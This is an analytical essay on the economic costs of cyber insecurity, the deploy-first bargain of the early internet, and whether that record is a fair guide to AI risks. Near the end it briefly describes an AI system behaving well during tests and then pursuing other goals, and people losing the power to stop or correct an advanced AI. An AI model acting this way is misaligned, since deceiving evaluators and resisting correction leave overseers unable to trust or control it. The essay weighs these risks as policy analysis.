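Shared suppliers undo some of the protection that variety provides. NotPetya entered through one accounting program that most companies operating in Ukraine used. Cyentia's *Information Risk Insights Study, Tsunami Edition* found that in incidents involving several organisations, attacks through suppliers caused the largest losses and reached the most secondary victims.

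Cloud services are concentrated too. CRN's *Microsoft's Eight-Hour Azure Outage* reports that an outage at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025 caused potential losses of $581 million, and that Microsoft's cloud failed for more than eight hours the following week. Such failures can also remove the tools people need to work manually. *Hospitals, airlines and governments hit by Microsoft outage* (Sellers 2026) reports that courts, hospitals and sheriff's offices lost their email in November 2026. It suggests that the greater risk for insurers may be what employees did to keep working.

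War removes the attacker's interest in a functioning economy, and bombs or blockades can prevent repairs. The evidence from Ukraine is fairly reassuring. The Irregular Warfare Initiative article puts Ukraine's losses from cyber attacks between 2013 and 2020 at about $720 million, while *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* cites an estimate of roughly $100 billion for physical damage in the first year of the full-scale invasion. But Russia could use missiles, and a state that couldn't reach its enemy in any other way might put far more effort into a cyber attack.

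Insurers may also refuse to cover attacks they consider acts of war. Zurich refused the food company Mondelez's $100 million claim for losses from NotPetya, partly on the grounds that the attack was an act of war.

### Modelled extremes

No such disaster has happened, so estimates of its cost come from scenarios. A modeller imagines an attack, assumes which systems fail and for how long, and calculates the resulting losses. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has published several scenarios. In one, an attack disables a major payments system (Tech Monitor). Another is about cloud services (Fortune, 2017), and a third, called Bashe, is about contagious ransomware (Security Boulevard, 2019). All the figures in the table come from scenarios and are not forecasts or measured losses.

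| Scenario | Modelled result |
|---|---|
| Attack on critical British infrastructure (Office for Budget Responsibility, 2022) | about £30 billion of extra government borrowing |
| Attack on a cloud provider (Lloyd's and Cyence, 2017) | $53 billion on average, up to $121.4 billion |
| Contagious ransomware (Bashe, 2019) | almost $200 billion |
| Blackout in the northeastern United States (Lloyd's, 2015) | $243 billion to more than $1 trillion |
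| Attack on a payments system (Lloyd's, 2023) | $3.5 trillion worldwide over five years |

These amounts measure different things. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's fiscal watchdog, estimated a temporary rise in borrowing equal to 1.1% of GDP. This increase includes lost tax and emergency spending, and could be larger or smaller than the economic damage. The $3.5 trillion is spread over five years, so it averages about 0.6% of world output a year. Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies (2014) describes a more severe scenario, Sybil Logic Bomb, whose extreme versions are almost as severe as the financial crisis of 2007 to 2012.

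Johansmeyer gives such results little credibility because they extrapolate too far from too little data. The estimated loss in the payments scenario is 350 times the usual figure for NotPetya. Still, a scenario can show which services an economy depends on, even if its total is unreliable. Judging the danger also requires knowing how likely the event is.

### What a record without a catastrophe proves

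In the 38 years since the Morris worm of 1988, no single cyber incident has cost anything close to $1 trillion, or a little under 1% of today's world output. Suppose that the chance of such a catastrophe is p in any year, and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of getting through 38 years without one is then:

chance of a clean record = (1 − p)^38

This falls to 5% when p is 7.6%, so the record rules out an annual chance above about 8% at the 95% confidence level. It is consistent with any lower chance.

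| Annual chance | Chance of 38 clean years | Chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 1% |
| 1% | 68% | 10% |
| 2% | 46% | 18% |
| 7.6% | 5% | 55% |

The internet would probably have avoided a catastrophic incident so far whether the annual chance of one was 0.1% or 1%, so its record hardly helps to distinguish between them. Ruling out a 1% annual chance with 95% confidence would take almost 300 years without such an incident.

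Even the 8% limit wrongly assumes that conditions stayed the same. A worm in 1988 could not have stopped hospitals, payments and car factories, because few of them depended on the internet. If only the 16 years since 2010 are comparable to the present, the limit rises to 17%. Better security may instead have lowered the risk, as Johansmeyer believes, but the old record would still be a poor measure of today's risk.

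The frequency of smaller incidents gives some more evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. Johansmeyer's list averages slightly less than one event a year above $800 million. Suppose larger events become rarer at a steady rate. With the tail index from the French complaint data, the annual chance of an event above $1 trillion is then about 0.01%. With an index of 0.5, near the top of the typical estimates from the American company data, it is 2.5%. If such a catastrophe cost $3.5 trillion, as in the payments scenario, the average cost would be about $0.5 billion a year at the lower chance and $88 billion at the higher one. At 7.6%, the highest chance consistent with the 38-year record, it would be about $265 billion a year, more than half of what Lukosiute and colleagues estimate for all cybercrime.

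## Was deploying first a tolerable bargain?

The record can't settle how likely a catastrophe is, but the ordinary losses of the past few decades are easier to judge. The argument that they were worth bearing has four premises:

1. The internet spread quickly because its safeguards were light.
2. Its benefits were very large.
3. The losses from insecurity were small beside those benefits.
4. Stronger safeguards early on would have cost more in delay than they saved.

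Marc Andreessen, who helped write the first popular web browser, agreed that the cybercrime people had warned about did happen, but thought that "if you did a societal accounting, it's been a gigantic advance" (interview quoted in Peterson, 2023, *Faith in the Future*).

### Odlyzko's case for muddling through

The fullest defence of deploying first is *Cybersecurity is not very important* (2019), an essay by Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota who had worked at Bell Labs. Fabius Maximus' *Why hackers haven't destroyed America* (2019) reprints long extracts from it. According to Odlyzko, security experts had spent decades promising that engineers could build secure systems, and warning of a "digital Pearl Harbor" if nobody paid for them. He rejects both claims. Engineers did not know how to make any complex system secure, and serious flaws kept turning up in programs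 people had used for years. And no cyber incident had hurt a large population as badly as Hurricane Maria hurt Puerto Rico in 2017.

Odlyzko's other evidence is that firms had mostly not bothered with simple protections that had existed for decades, such as backups, staff training and two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password. He told Communications of the ACM that such measures could have prevented most of the damaging attacks. If firms left these measures unused and the world still did well, the losses can't have been very important to those firms. Improbable Research's *How much cybersecurity is enough to save the world?* (2019) quotes the essay's conclusion that the "bean counters" had understood the basic issues better than the technologists.

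Odlyzko (2003), in *Economics, Psychology, and Sociology of Security*, explains how people can live with insecure systems by comparing safeguards to speed bumps. They slow an attack down until a bank clerk, an auditor or the police can deal with it, even if they don't stop it. In the 1980s, while cryptographers were working on digital signatures, offices adopted the fax machine. A faxed signature is almost worthless as proof, because anyone can copy it from one page to another. But a fax was usually one step in a deal that also involved phone calls and paper records, and nobody used one to complete the purchase of a house, so a forger could seldom gain much before someone noticed.

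Odlyzko (2010), in *Providing Security With Insecure Systems*, applies the same idea to elections. Researchers had found weaknesses in every electronic voting system in use, so officials were moving towards machines that also keep a paper record. People can tamper with paper too, but not as quickly or on such a scale. A similar fallback worked well when Britain's air traffic control system failed by accident in August 2023. Airlines had to cancel or divert many flights, but every plane already in the air landed safely with backup communications and manual flying, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium*.

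In the interview, published in September 2019, Odlyzko still expected a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" at some point. Odlyzko thought the best preparation was the ability to recover quickly, which would help just as much after a solar storm. Otherwise, Odlyzko thought firms were treating security as important but not urgent, and expected them to stay ahead of criminals without redesigning the internet.

That forecast depends on having time to make repairs, and that time has shrunk. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, reports that five years ago attackers took about ten months to start exploiting a newly disclosed flaw. They now take about three hours, while organisations take 243 days on average to install a patch. Patching as problems arise, the main form of improvised repair, therefore protects much less than it did. Backups and paper records still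 help however fast the attackers are, and the new figures don't refute Odlyzko's account of the years before 2019.

### Did light safeguards make the internet grow?

Peterson founded a company in 1998 to protect online share trading with smart cards, which would have identified the customer and signed each order. Its demonstrations showed how a thief could collect passwords with a fake broker's website, and how the card would prevent this. The brokers weren't interested, and their business grew quickly without the cards. About 20 years later, they had added some form of second check, though Peterson considers it weaker than the smart card. The story fits the premise, but it doesn't show that smart cards would have slowed the market, because hardly any brokers tried them.

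There is better evidence that people resist safeguards that get in their way. Odlyzko points out that good secretaries know when they can safely sign for the boss, and that a system that made this impossible would slow down the office. In offices that gave up paper, managers seemed to get round this by sharing their passwords with their secretaries.

Online shops face a similar choice with the security code on a payment card. They can charge a card without asking for the code, according to Complex Systems' *Secrets designed to be divulged and other payment oddities*, and each shop balances easier payment against more fraud. In an invented example, a shop has $1 million of honest orders a year, makes a 20% profit on them, and loses $10,000 to fraud. An extra check would stop 80% of the fraud, saving $8,000, but 5% of honest customers would give up before paying, which would cost the shop $10,000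 in profit, so the shop is better off without the check. Complex Systems' *Fraud levels are a policy choice* makes the general point that "the optimal amount of fraud is greater than zero." Society has more reason than the shop to want the check, because most of the customers who give up will buy the same thing elsewhere.

But some strong safeguards require almost no effort from users. The encryption that protects web traffic (SSL, or TLS) spread widely because it works without users doing anything, as Odlyzko acknowledges. So the premise seems right about safeguards that people have to operate themselves, but doubtful about those that engineers can make automatic.

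### What the internet is worth

Many of the internet's benefits don't appear in GDP because people don't pay for them. To value a free service, economists ask how much money someone would need to be as well off without it. In a choice experiment, researchers offer people money to give up a service for a while, and carry out some of the offers so that people have a reason to answer honestly. If half the users of a map service would give it up for $20 a month, the typical user values it at about $20 a month.

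Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) ran such experiments with almost 40,000 people in 13 countries for *The Digital Welfare of Nations*. They valued ten popular digital goods, many of them free, at more than $2.5 trillion a year, or about 6% of the countries' combined GDP. NBER's *Estimating Consumer Welfare Gains from Free Online Services* puts the American share at $1.29 trillion, which is about 5% of American GDP, or roughly $3,850 per person.

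There are reasons to treat this as a rough figure. *Digital Goods Have Increased Total Consumer Welfare Across 13 Nations* (Tufts, 2023) reports that the participants were Facebook users, and people who don't use Facebook may value digital services less. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, according to the affiliations listed by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Someone who gives up a social network while all their friends stay on it also loses more than they would if the network had never existed. On the other hand, the total covers only ten consumer services, a small part of the internet, and leaves out most of what companies gain from email, online sales and shared data.

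The same method can measure how much a free service adds to economic growth. Brynjolfsson (2025) adds the value of the service to people's ordinary income and compares the sum with their income before the service existed. By this measure, Facebook added a total of 0.68 percentage points to growth between 2003 and 2017, or about 0.05 points a year. By 2017, this one website was therefore worth slightly more than a yearly loss of 0.5% of GDP, the British government's estimate for cyber attacks.

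The benefits therefore seem very large, and many times the losses unless the highest loss estimates are right. The ten services alone are worth 6% of GDP, which is 12 times a loss of 0.5%.

### Why the totals are the wrong comparison

Andreessen's societal accounting compares all the benefits of the internet with all the harm. That shows whether the internet was better than no internet, but the engineers and companies who built it could also have built it slightly differently. Suppose the internet brings benefits of $100 and losses of $10, and that a $1 safeguard would halve the losses. People are $90 better off without the safeguard and $94 better off with it. Leaving it out is a mistake even though the internet is a bargain either way.

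A high total can also make deploying first look like a worse choice than it was. If losses were $80 and no available safeguard would have prevented any of them, deploying first would still have been the right choice. Many losses to investment scams are of this kind.

The test therefore has to take one safeguard at a time:

net gain = losses avoided − cost of the safeguard − benefits lost to delay

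Only a net reduction in losses counts as a benefit. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that chip cards had brought in-person card fraud down to zero but left an online problem, according to openparliament.ca. If some thieves moved from shops to websites, the money they stole online has to be subtracted from the savings.

Delay can be the largest cost of a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard puts the whole internet permanently a year behind. Each year people get the previous year's benefits, so the total loss to date equals one year of benefits at the current level, or 6% of GDP. If the safeguard halves yearly losses of 0.5% of GDP, it saves 0.25% a year and takes 24 years to make up for the delay. A one-month delay would cost 0.5% of GDP, which the same safeguard would make up in two years.

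This is a good argument against keeping the internet closed until it was secure, but a weak one against most actual safeguards, which would have delayed one product by a few months while the rest of the internet kept growing. Odlyzko's own evidence further weakens the fourth premise. If simple, familiar measures could have prevented most of the damaging attacks, much of the available protection required no delay.

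### Microsoft's two-month halt

Worms regularly shut down large parts of the internet in the early 2000s, many by exploiting flaws in Microsoft's software. In early 2002, under pressure from customers and governments, Microsoft had 8,500 employees stop working on new Windows features and spend two months learning from security engineers how to write safer software. Healey counts this among the changes that made computers less vulnerable.

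Suppose Microsoft had done the same in 1998, just before the worst worms. The halt used 17,000 months of work, or about 1,400 years. Assuming a year of an employee's work cost $300,000 in today's money, including offices and equipment, that comes to about $425 million. Customers would also have waited two months longer for new features. Assuming 500 million users valued those features at $12 a year each, the delay would have cost them another $1 billion, for a total of about $1.4 billion.

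For the cost side of the calculation, Healey uses Johansmeyer's estimate that worms cost more than $250 billion between 1999 and 2004, in 2025 dollars. That figure is much too high for this purpose. About $217 billion of it comes from the four email worms, whose costs are among the least reliable on Johansmeyer's list. Those worms also relied largely on people opening an attachment, which safer code might not have prevented. Their $217 billion is the first of three deductions in the table.

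| Assumption | Losses avoided |
|---|---|
| The halt prevents all the worm losses | $250 billion |
| The four email worms don't count | $33 billion |
| The remaining estimates are also ten times too high | $3.3 billion |
| The halt prevents only a quarter of what is left | $0.8 billion |

An earlier halt would easily have paid for itself under the first two assumptions, and more than twice over under the third. Under the last, the savings would have covered the staff costs but not the cost of the delay. A quarter may be realistic, because retraining programmers does not repair software customers have already installed. The SQL Slammer worm, for example, spread across the internet in January 2003, nearly a year after the real halt.

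The calculation also leaves out what Microsoft had to keep spending on security after the two months were over, and the benefit customers kept getting from safer software long after 2004. On balance, Microsoft probably should have acted sooner. One can accept that and still take a very favourable view of the internet as a whole, since even $33 billion over six years is tiny compared with what people gained from being online.

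### Who gained and who paid

A comparison of totals can also hide the fact that the people who gained were not always the people who lost, so the benefits don't necessarily compensate the victims. The average American gets about $3,850 a year from the ten services that Brynjolfsson and colleagues valued. The average investment fraud complaint to the FBI in 2025 reported a loss of about $118,000, which is about 30 years of that benefit.

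A defender of the bargain can reply that most of the gains went to ordinary users. Facebook was worth $284 billion a year to its users in the 13 countries, while Meta earned $115 billion from advertising worldwide on Facebook and its two other main services, according to NBER. The gains were also larger relative to income for poorer people and poorer countries. Some losses are shared too, as when a bank refunds a stolen payment and recovers the cost from all its customers. But this defense fits card fraud better than scams, because scam victims usually get nothing back.

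The companies that could have prevented the losses often didn't have to pay for them. Edge's *The Threat* gives the example of payment cards, where one bank supplies a shop's card terminal and another issues the customer's card. If the first bank chooses a cheaper terminal, fraud may rise, but the second bank pays for it. Healey led an investment bank's response to several worms. The bank had a strong security team, but the flaws were in Microsoft's products. At one point the bank cut itself off from the internet for a week, and it lost millions of dollars.

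Ordinary customers mostly lose time. According to net.wars' *The Sutton effect*, a company's share price has often recovered within a year of a breach or failed update, while its customers may have spent hours replacing cards and checking credit reports. Most of the 147 million victims of the 2017 theft from the credit bureau Equifax had never chosen to give the company their data. Odlyzko accepts part of this criticism, and told Communications of the ACM that companies that suffered such thefts had wrongly considered the risk too small to justify strong security. But his concession covers only the companies' own losses, not those of the people whose data they held.

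### Schneier's case for regulation

The security writer Bruce Schneier has argued for decades that markets won't correct this on their own. Most recently, *Recent Outages Have Economic Causes* (Schneier, 2026) makes the argument after a week in November 2026 when Microsoft, Apple, United Airlines and several banks all had failures. Schneier believes that the failures were unrelated and that none was an attack. The common factor was that backup systems and spare capacity cost money every quarter and bring in no revenue until something breaks. Much of the infrastructure is old and has been patched for decades, and hobbyists maintain a surprising amount of it for free. When it fails, companies can leave part of the loss to the public, such as passengers stuck at an airport. Schneier proposes regulation with real enforcement and large fines, together with stricter antitrust law.

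The Microsoft outage cost the company perhaps $500 million, while the estimated damage was more than $7 billion. Suppose a backup system costing $1 billion would have prevented the outage. It would have saved society a net $6 billion, but Microsoft would have lost $500 million by building it. A fine or a duty to compensate customers would change that calculation.

Schneier's essay shows that companies have a reason to spend too little on reliability, but not how much more they should spend, because it does not estimate what the extra reliability would cost. Badly written rules could also make things worse. One reader of Schneier, in *What Will It Take?*, objects that if a law requires three specific measures, companies will adopt only those, even after they are out of date. The reader would prefer to make companies liable for the damage, so that their insurers have to find out which measures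 work. But a small firm can go bankrupt before it pays, and in the 1990s the threat of lawsuits might have kept some useful products off the market, though nobody knows how many.

### Choices that became hard to reverse

Deploying first is easier to defend if fixing weaknesses later costs about the same as fixing them before deployment. Some of the internet's weaknesses have turned out to be very expensive to fix later.

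Much of the software that runs the internet is written in C, a programming language that lets a program write data beyond the space set aside for it. Attackers use this mistake, called a buffer overrun, to run their own instructions on someone else's computer. Peisert (2022) complains in *Unsafe at Any Clock Speed* that programmers still started new projects in C after 45 years of such problems. Newer languages such as Rust prevent the mistake, but companies are reluctant to rewrite old code that works. One alternative is CHERI, a processor design that limits the damage unsafe code can do. Developing it into a prototype took ten years and $250 million.

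Peisert also argues that safer designs were available early on. Multics, an operating system from the 1960s, had much stronger protection than most of its successors. In 1974 two US Air Force researchers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, found that Multics was not yet secure and suggested how to make it so. In 2002 they wrote that researchers had since shown the approach worked, but that the main vendors had largely ignored it. Peisert blames companies that put profit and new features ahead of security, though the article also calls the slow adoption of safer technology "something of a mystery".

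Convenience partly explains the choice of less secure systems. A reader of Schneier's blog who had used Multics remembered it as more secure than its rival Unix but more painful to use. Some of the tools that Peisert recommends also came too late for the early internet, so it would be unfair to blame its engineers for not using them. The older safe languages, such as Java, were unsuitable for the lowest layers of a system, and Rust did not exist in the 1990s. Even Schneier wrote in 2021 that nobody yet had the technology to build a truly secure internet.

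The objection does show that the cost of deploying first is larger than the losses so far, because it includes the cost of replacing old code or continuing to use it for decades more. Companies that chose C for a product they expected to last five years had little reason to consider this cost. The same choice is much harder to excuse now that verified software and safe languages are available.

### Harms that the totals leave out

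Most estimates of the financial cost leave out espionage and lost privacy. A 2015 theft involved both. According to Schneier, Chinese military hackers stole a government office's personal records on about 22 million Americans with security clearances.

Odlyzko has a good reply about privacy in general. Most of the privacy people have lost online went to companies that design their products to collect personal data, and better security would not stop them. But the reply doesn't cover theft. Having your medical records leaked to strangers is a different harm from seeing a targeted advert, and it results from insecurity, even if it is less common.

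Physical harm is rarer still, except in hospitals. A University of Minnesota study estimated that ransomware attacks killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021, as the Blavatnik School of Government reports. Medicare is the American public insurance scheme, mainly for people over 65, so the estimate leaves out most younger patients. It is also hard to attribute the death of someone already very ill to a computer failure. American regulators value preventing a death at roughly $13 million, which puts the cost of these deaths at $90 million to $145 million a year, about a thousandth of 0.5% of American GDP.

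Adding these deaths to the total therefore hardly changes it, even if the true count is ten times higher. But many people would object to the method, because the patients received nothing in exchange for the risk and no later repair can help them. Someone who takes this view can accept the bargain for online shopping and still reject it for hospital systems. In *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, Schneier (2019) accepts that Odlyzko's argument has been true so far, but worries that it will stop being true as computers take physical control of more machines.

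### Tolerable and optimal

Odlyzko compares computer security with road safety. Americans accept about 42,000 deaths a year on the roads because they don't want much lower speed limits or devices that check whether a driver is sober. Perfect safety would require people to give up more than they are willing to, both on the roads and online.

The driving figures also support the other side. Between 1980 and 2000, safer cars and roads, seat belts and stricter drink-driving enforcement cut deaths per mile by more than half. Americans drove 80% more over those years, so at the 1980 death rate about 90,000 people would have died in 2000. Society tolerated the 1980 rate too, and driving was probably worth its risks even then, but if everyone had concluded that nothing needed to change, tens of thousands of people a year would have died unnecessarily. Peisert credits some of the progress to Ralph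 Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which helped bring about compulsory safety measures.

Odlyzko expects firms to keep raising the level of security gradually, and doesn't claim that the present level is the best one. His disagreement with Schneier is mostly about whether firms will raise it fast enough without being forced to. Firms' behaviour can't settle this, because it shows only what losses they were willing to bear themselves when other people bore part of the total.

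### Losses of 0.5% and 5% of GDP

If losses from insecurity are 0.5% of GDP, the claim that the internet was worth having despite them is easy to defend, because the ten services alone are worth 12 times as much. The services would be worth only slightly more than losses of 5% of GDP, and about the same in the United States. The claim would probably still hold, because the value of the ten services excludes most of what businesses gain from the internet, but it would depend on benefits that nobody has measured as carefully.

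The claim that opening the internet early was better than holding it back until it was safer is more sensitive to the size of the losses. If losses were 0.5% of GDP, a safeguard that halved them would take 24 years to make up for delaying the whole internet by a year. If losses were 5%, the same safeguard would save 2.5% of GDP a year and make up for the delay in less than two and a half years, so a one-year delay would have been well worth it. Making up for a ten-year delay would still have taken about 24 years, and only if engineers had used the time to find a design that halved the losses.

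Some defenders of the bargain go further and say that companies were right to omit the safeguards they did. This argument fails even if losses were only 0.5% of GDP, because the national total has little to do with whether a particular safeguard was worth its price. Backups were cheap in the 1990s, and an earlier halt at Microsoft would probably have paid for itself. If losses were really 5% of GDP, companies missed many more worthwhile safeguards, including expensive ones that would not have been worth buying at 0.5%.

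## Are the internet's losses a fair guide to the risks of AI?

The internet's losses are probably a fair guide to some AI risks, such as fraud, but there are good reasons to doubt that they are a fair guide to the worst ones. This matters because people who want light rules for AI often cite the internet as a precedent. If a yearly loss of about 0.5% of GDP was a fair price for opening the internet early, perhaps companies should also release AI models early and fix weaknesses as they appear. That follows only if the losses from AI will be like the internet's.

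### The argument from the internet's record

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has long made this argument. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, Thierer (2023) compares the precautionary principle, under which the law restricts a new technology until its makers show that it is safe, with "permissionless innovation", under which people can mostly build what they like unless a technology is shown to be harmful.

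The American government chose permissionless innovation for the internet in the 1990s. The R Street Institute's *The Policy Origins of the Digital Revolution* (2024) credits this to a 1997 framework in which the Clinton administration asked governments to avoid undue restrictions on online trade. Ira Magaziner, who helped write the framework, argued that the internet changed so quickly that any rule tied to one technology would be out of date before it took effect. The institute wants the same approach for AI, with no licences for new models, existing laws and courts to deal with harm, and the burden of proof on anyone who wants to stop a product.

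The institute's evidence is mostly about benefits. The digital economy made up 10% of American GDP in 2022, and 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies are American. Stout and Fruits (2025), in *AI, Entrepreneurialism, and the Next Technological Ecosystem*, argue that the economic results of past technologies, including the commercial internet, depended on the institutions around them. But the institute doesn't estimate what insecurity cost, or how much of the growth would have happened under stricter rules. Thierer makes an exception for technologies that pose a concrete, near-term threat, according to the R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, and much of the dispute about AI is over whether it poses such a threat.

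In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, whose effects arrived over decades as organisations learned to use them. Their follow-up for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), points out that companies countered worms without anyone restricting access to computers. They improved their operating systems, tested and patched them more carefully, and paid outsiders to report flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor want the same kind of "resilience" against AI, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

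They also point to software that searches for flaws automatically, for example by feeding a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs. Such tools have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them for free. Defenders seem to have gained more from them than attackers have, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the internet's transition was painful. Fifteen-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines, and government intervention might plausibly have reduced the harm. They also accept that attackers, unlike hospitals or banks, can start using AI without a slow process of adoption. Slow adoption is their main reason for expecting AI's economic effects to be gradual, so their case on security depends instead on defenders keeping up.

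### Why critics reject the comparison

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the absence of black balls so far to luck, not careful policy. Nuclear weapons require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough to make one, hundreds of people might each have destroyed a city, and no government could have dealt with the problem by repairing the damage afterwards.

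On this view, the internet was one more grey ball, and we learn little about the next ball from having drawn it. Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. The economist Robin Hanson replies in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that nobody has produced a data series showing small groups doing more and more damage with bombs, germs or hacking. His objection is fair against the claim that the danger is already growing, but weaker against the claim that it could rise suddenly, since a series on bomb damage up to 1944 would not have predicted Hiroshima.

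Other critics object that AI spreads and improves too quickly for the internet to be a guide. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. Among legal professionals, AI use rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Such figures can overstate how much people rely on a technology. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5% of working hours.

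The larger disagreement is about whether AI will improve itself. The AI Futures Project expects this to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems far more capable than any today. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who estimates a 60% chance that AI will reach this point by 2028. If it does, a slow start would be little evidence of what comes later. *AI is not normal technology* points out that technologies can all arrive gradually and still differ in other ways.

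### How the choice of comparison decides the answer

A reference class is a set of past cases used to judge how a new case will turn out. A car insurer predicts a driver's accidents from the records of similar drivers, perhaps people of the same age in the same city. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that choosing a slightly different group might change the insurer's estimate by 20%, but they think no useful class exists for human extinction caused by AI. They draw lessons about defence from the internet but don't use it to calculate AI's risks.

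*Multitudinous outside views* points out that choosing a reference class already requires a view about which cases are similar. A class of personal computers and the internet contains no catastrophes, but a class of newly dominant species contains many. The two sides disagree about whether AI is more like a computer network or a new species.

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) shows how much the estimated risk depends on the choice of reference class. The table gives averages for several classes that might predict whether superhuman AI would cause human extinction.

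| Reference class | Bad outcome | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Another species goes extinct | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Humans go extinct | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | A serious defect | 2.3% |
| Current AI systems | An incident kills everyone | 0.07% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids | Humans go extinct | 0.005% |

The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest. Even within a single class, the estimate can depend on how its members are counted. No invention has caused human extinction, so the figure for inventions comes from a formula that starts with an assumed probability and lowers it for each invention that didn't cause extinction. After n such inventions, the estimated chance that the next one will is 0.5 ÷ (n + 1). That gives about 0.6% after 81 inventions, but about 6% if someone sorts the same inventions into seven broad categories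 and counts those instead.

Critics call this exercise "reference-class tennis" because each side answers the other with its favourite comparison. Freitas-Groff thinks it is still useful because it shows what someone must believe to reach a high or low estimate. The overall estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

Comparisons with other technologies also help identify which features matter. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, partly because governments can control the supply of enriched uranium. Narayanan and Kapoor object that AI has no such bottleneck, and that rivals match the best models within months. They prefer to compare AI to encryption. The US government restricted encryption exports and investigated a programmer for releasing encryption software, but later dropped most of these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking. For accidents, they compare AI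 to nuclear power, where the damage is mostly local, so countries have their own reasons to regulate.

### What made internet losses bearable

One can ask what made the internet's losses bearable and which AI risks share those features, instead of putting all of AI in one class.

Most internet losses are spread over many victims, and the rest of society can absorb each victim's loss. AI-assisted fraud is similar. Fox 5 NY's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) says that people sent the FBI 22,364 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million. Criminals used AI to clone voices and make false profiles, identity documents and videos. The losses averaged about $40,000 per complaint, twice the average for all complaints, but made up only 4% of total reported losses.

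That 4% is a rough guide to AI's share. Many victims never learn that a voice or photograph was artificial, so the true number of cases is probably higher. But some of the scams would have worked without AI, and those losses are not an added cost of the technology. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) notes that the FBI included a section on AI for the first time in 25 years, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

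Spreading harm across many people makes it easier to bear only if each person's share is small. A pandemic deliberately started with AI's help would also have many victims, but they would lose their lives rather than part of their savings. If people lost control of an advanced AI system and could no longer stop or correct it, there might be nobody unaffected to help the rest.

The cost of each scam or attack on the internet has also been limited so far. The harm from faulty AI advice is usually limited too, because one bad answer affects one person's money or health. But if millions of people consult the same model, they may all get the same bad answer. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this danger and compare it to the worms that spread in the 2000s because so many computers ran Windows.

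Biological attacks may have no comparable limit. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, five moderately skilled people work for a year on a disease that can kill billions after a single release. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical experience that no chatbot can supply. They recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA for everyone else. Both sides therefore support controls on synthetic DNA, which have to be in place before the first attack, whereas companies secured the internet after attacks had begun.

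People also noticed most internet attacks soon enough to respond. Many AI failures are just as obvious. The AI Futures Project describes how an untested update in 2025 caused Grok, a popular chatbot, to call itself "MechaHitler". Within hours, the company briefly took the chatbot down. Other failures take longer to find. An AI tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

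Some harms might be deliberately hidden. Researchers worry that an AI system could behave well during tests, then pursue other goals once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor see this deception as an engineering problem, partly because developers can examine a model's internals. That approach may work, but the internet offers little experience of defending against a program that changes its behaviour to pass a test. The internet's harms are not all visible either. A reader of Schneier's blog objected that foreign governments may already have access to industrial systems and be saving it until they need it.

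Some AI harms are also harder to repair. When a company publishes an "open-weight" model, which people can download and run themselves, it can't recall the copies or force anyone to install a safer version. Ordinary misuse of such a model may still be repairable, because defenders can patch the systems that criminals use it to attack. But nobody can reverse deaths in a pandemic, and people can repair an AI system only if they still have the power to change it.

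### Skilled attackers and AI agents

The internet owes some of its safety to a shortage of skilled attackers. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, discusses this shortage in *Does the digital security equilibrium hold under AI?* (2025), an essay for the Blavatnik School of Government. He notes that the most sophisticated attacks, such as the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear programme, took years of preparation. Few groups could manage that, and those that could were mostly governments, which had reason to fear retaliation.

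Martin thought AI was weakening this protection by making attacks cheaper and easier. A terrorist group with the same abilities as a government might not show the same restraint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in ten million would destroy a city if they could. If 10,000 people have the means, the chance that any of them would do it is about one in a thousand. If 100 million people have the means, about ten of them would.

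The evidence from 2026 supports Martin's concern about access. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities. According to Lawfare, the US government banned worldwide access to it in June and stopped OpenAI from releasing its latest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. The restrictions were a clear but brief departure from deploying first. But Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that companies were soon using Chinese open-weight models with similar abilities. This suggests that such bans may gain only a little time.

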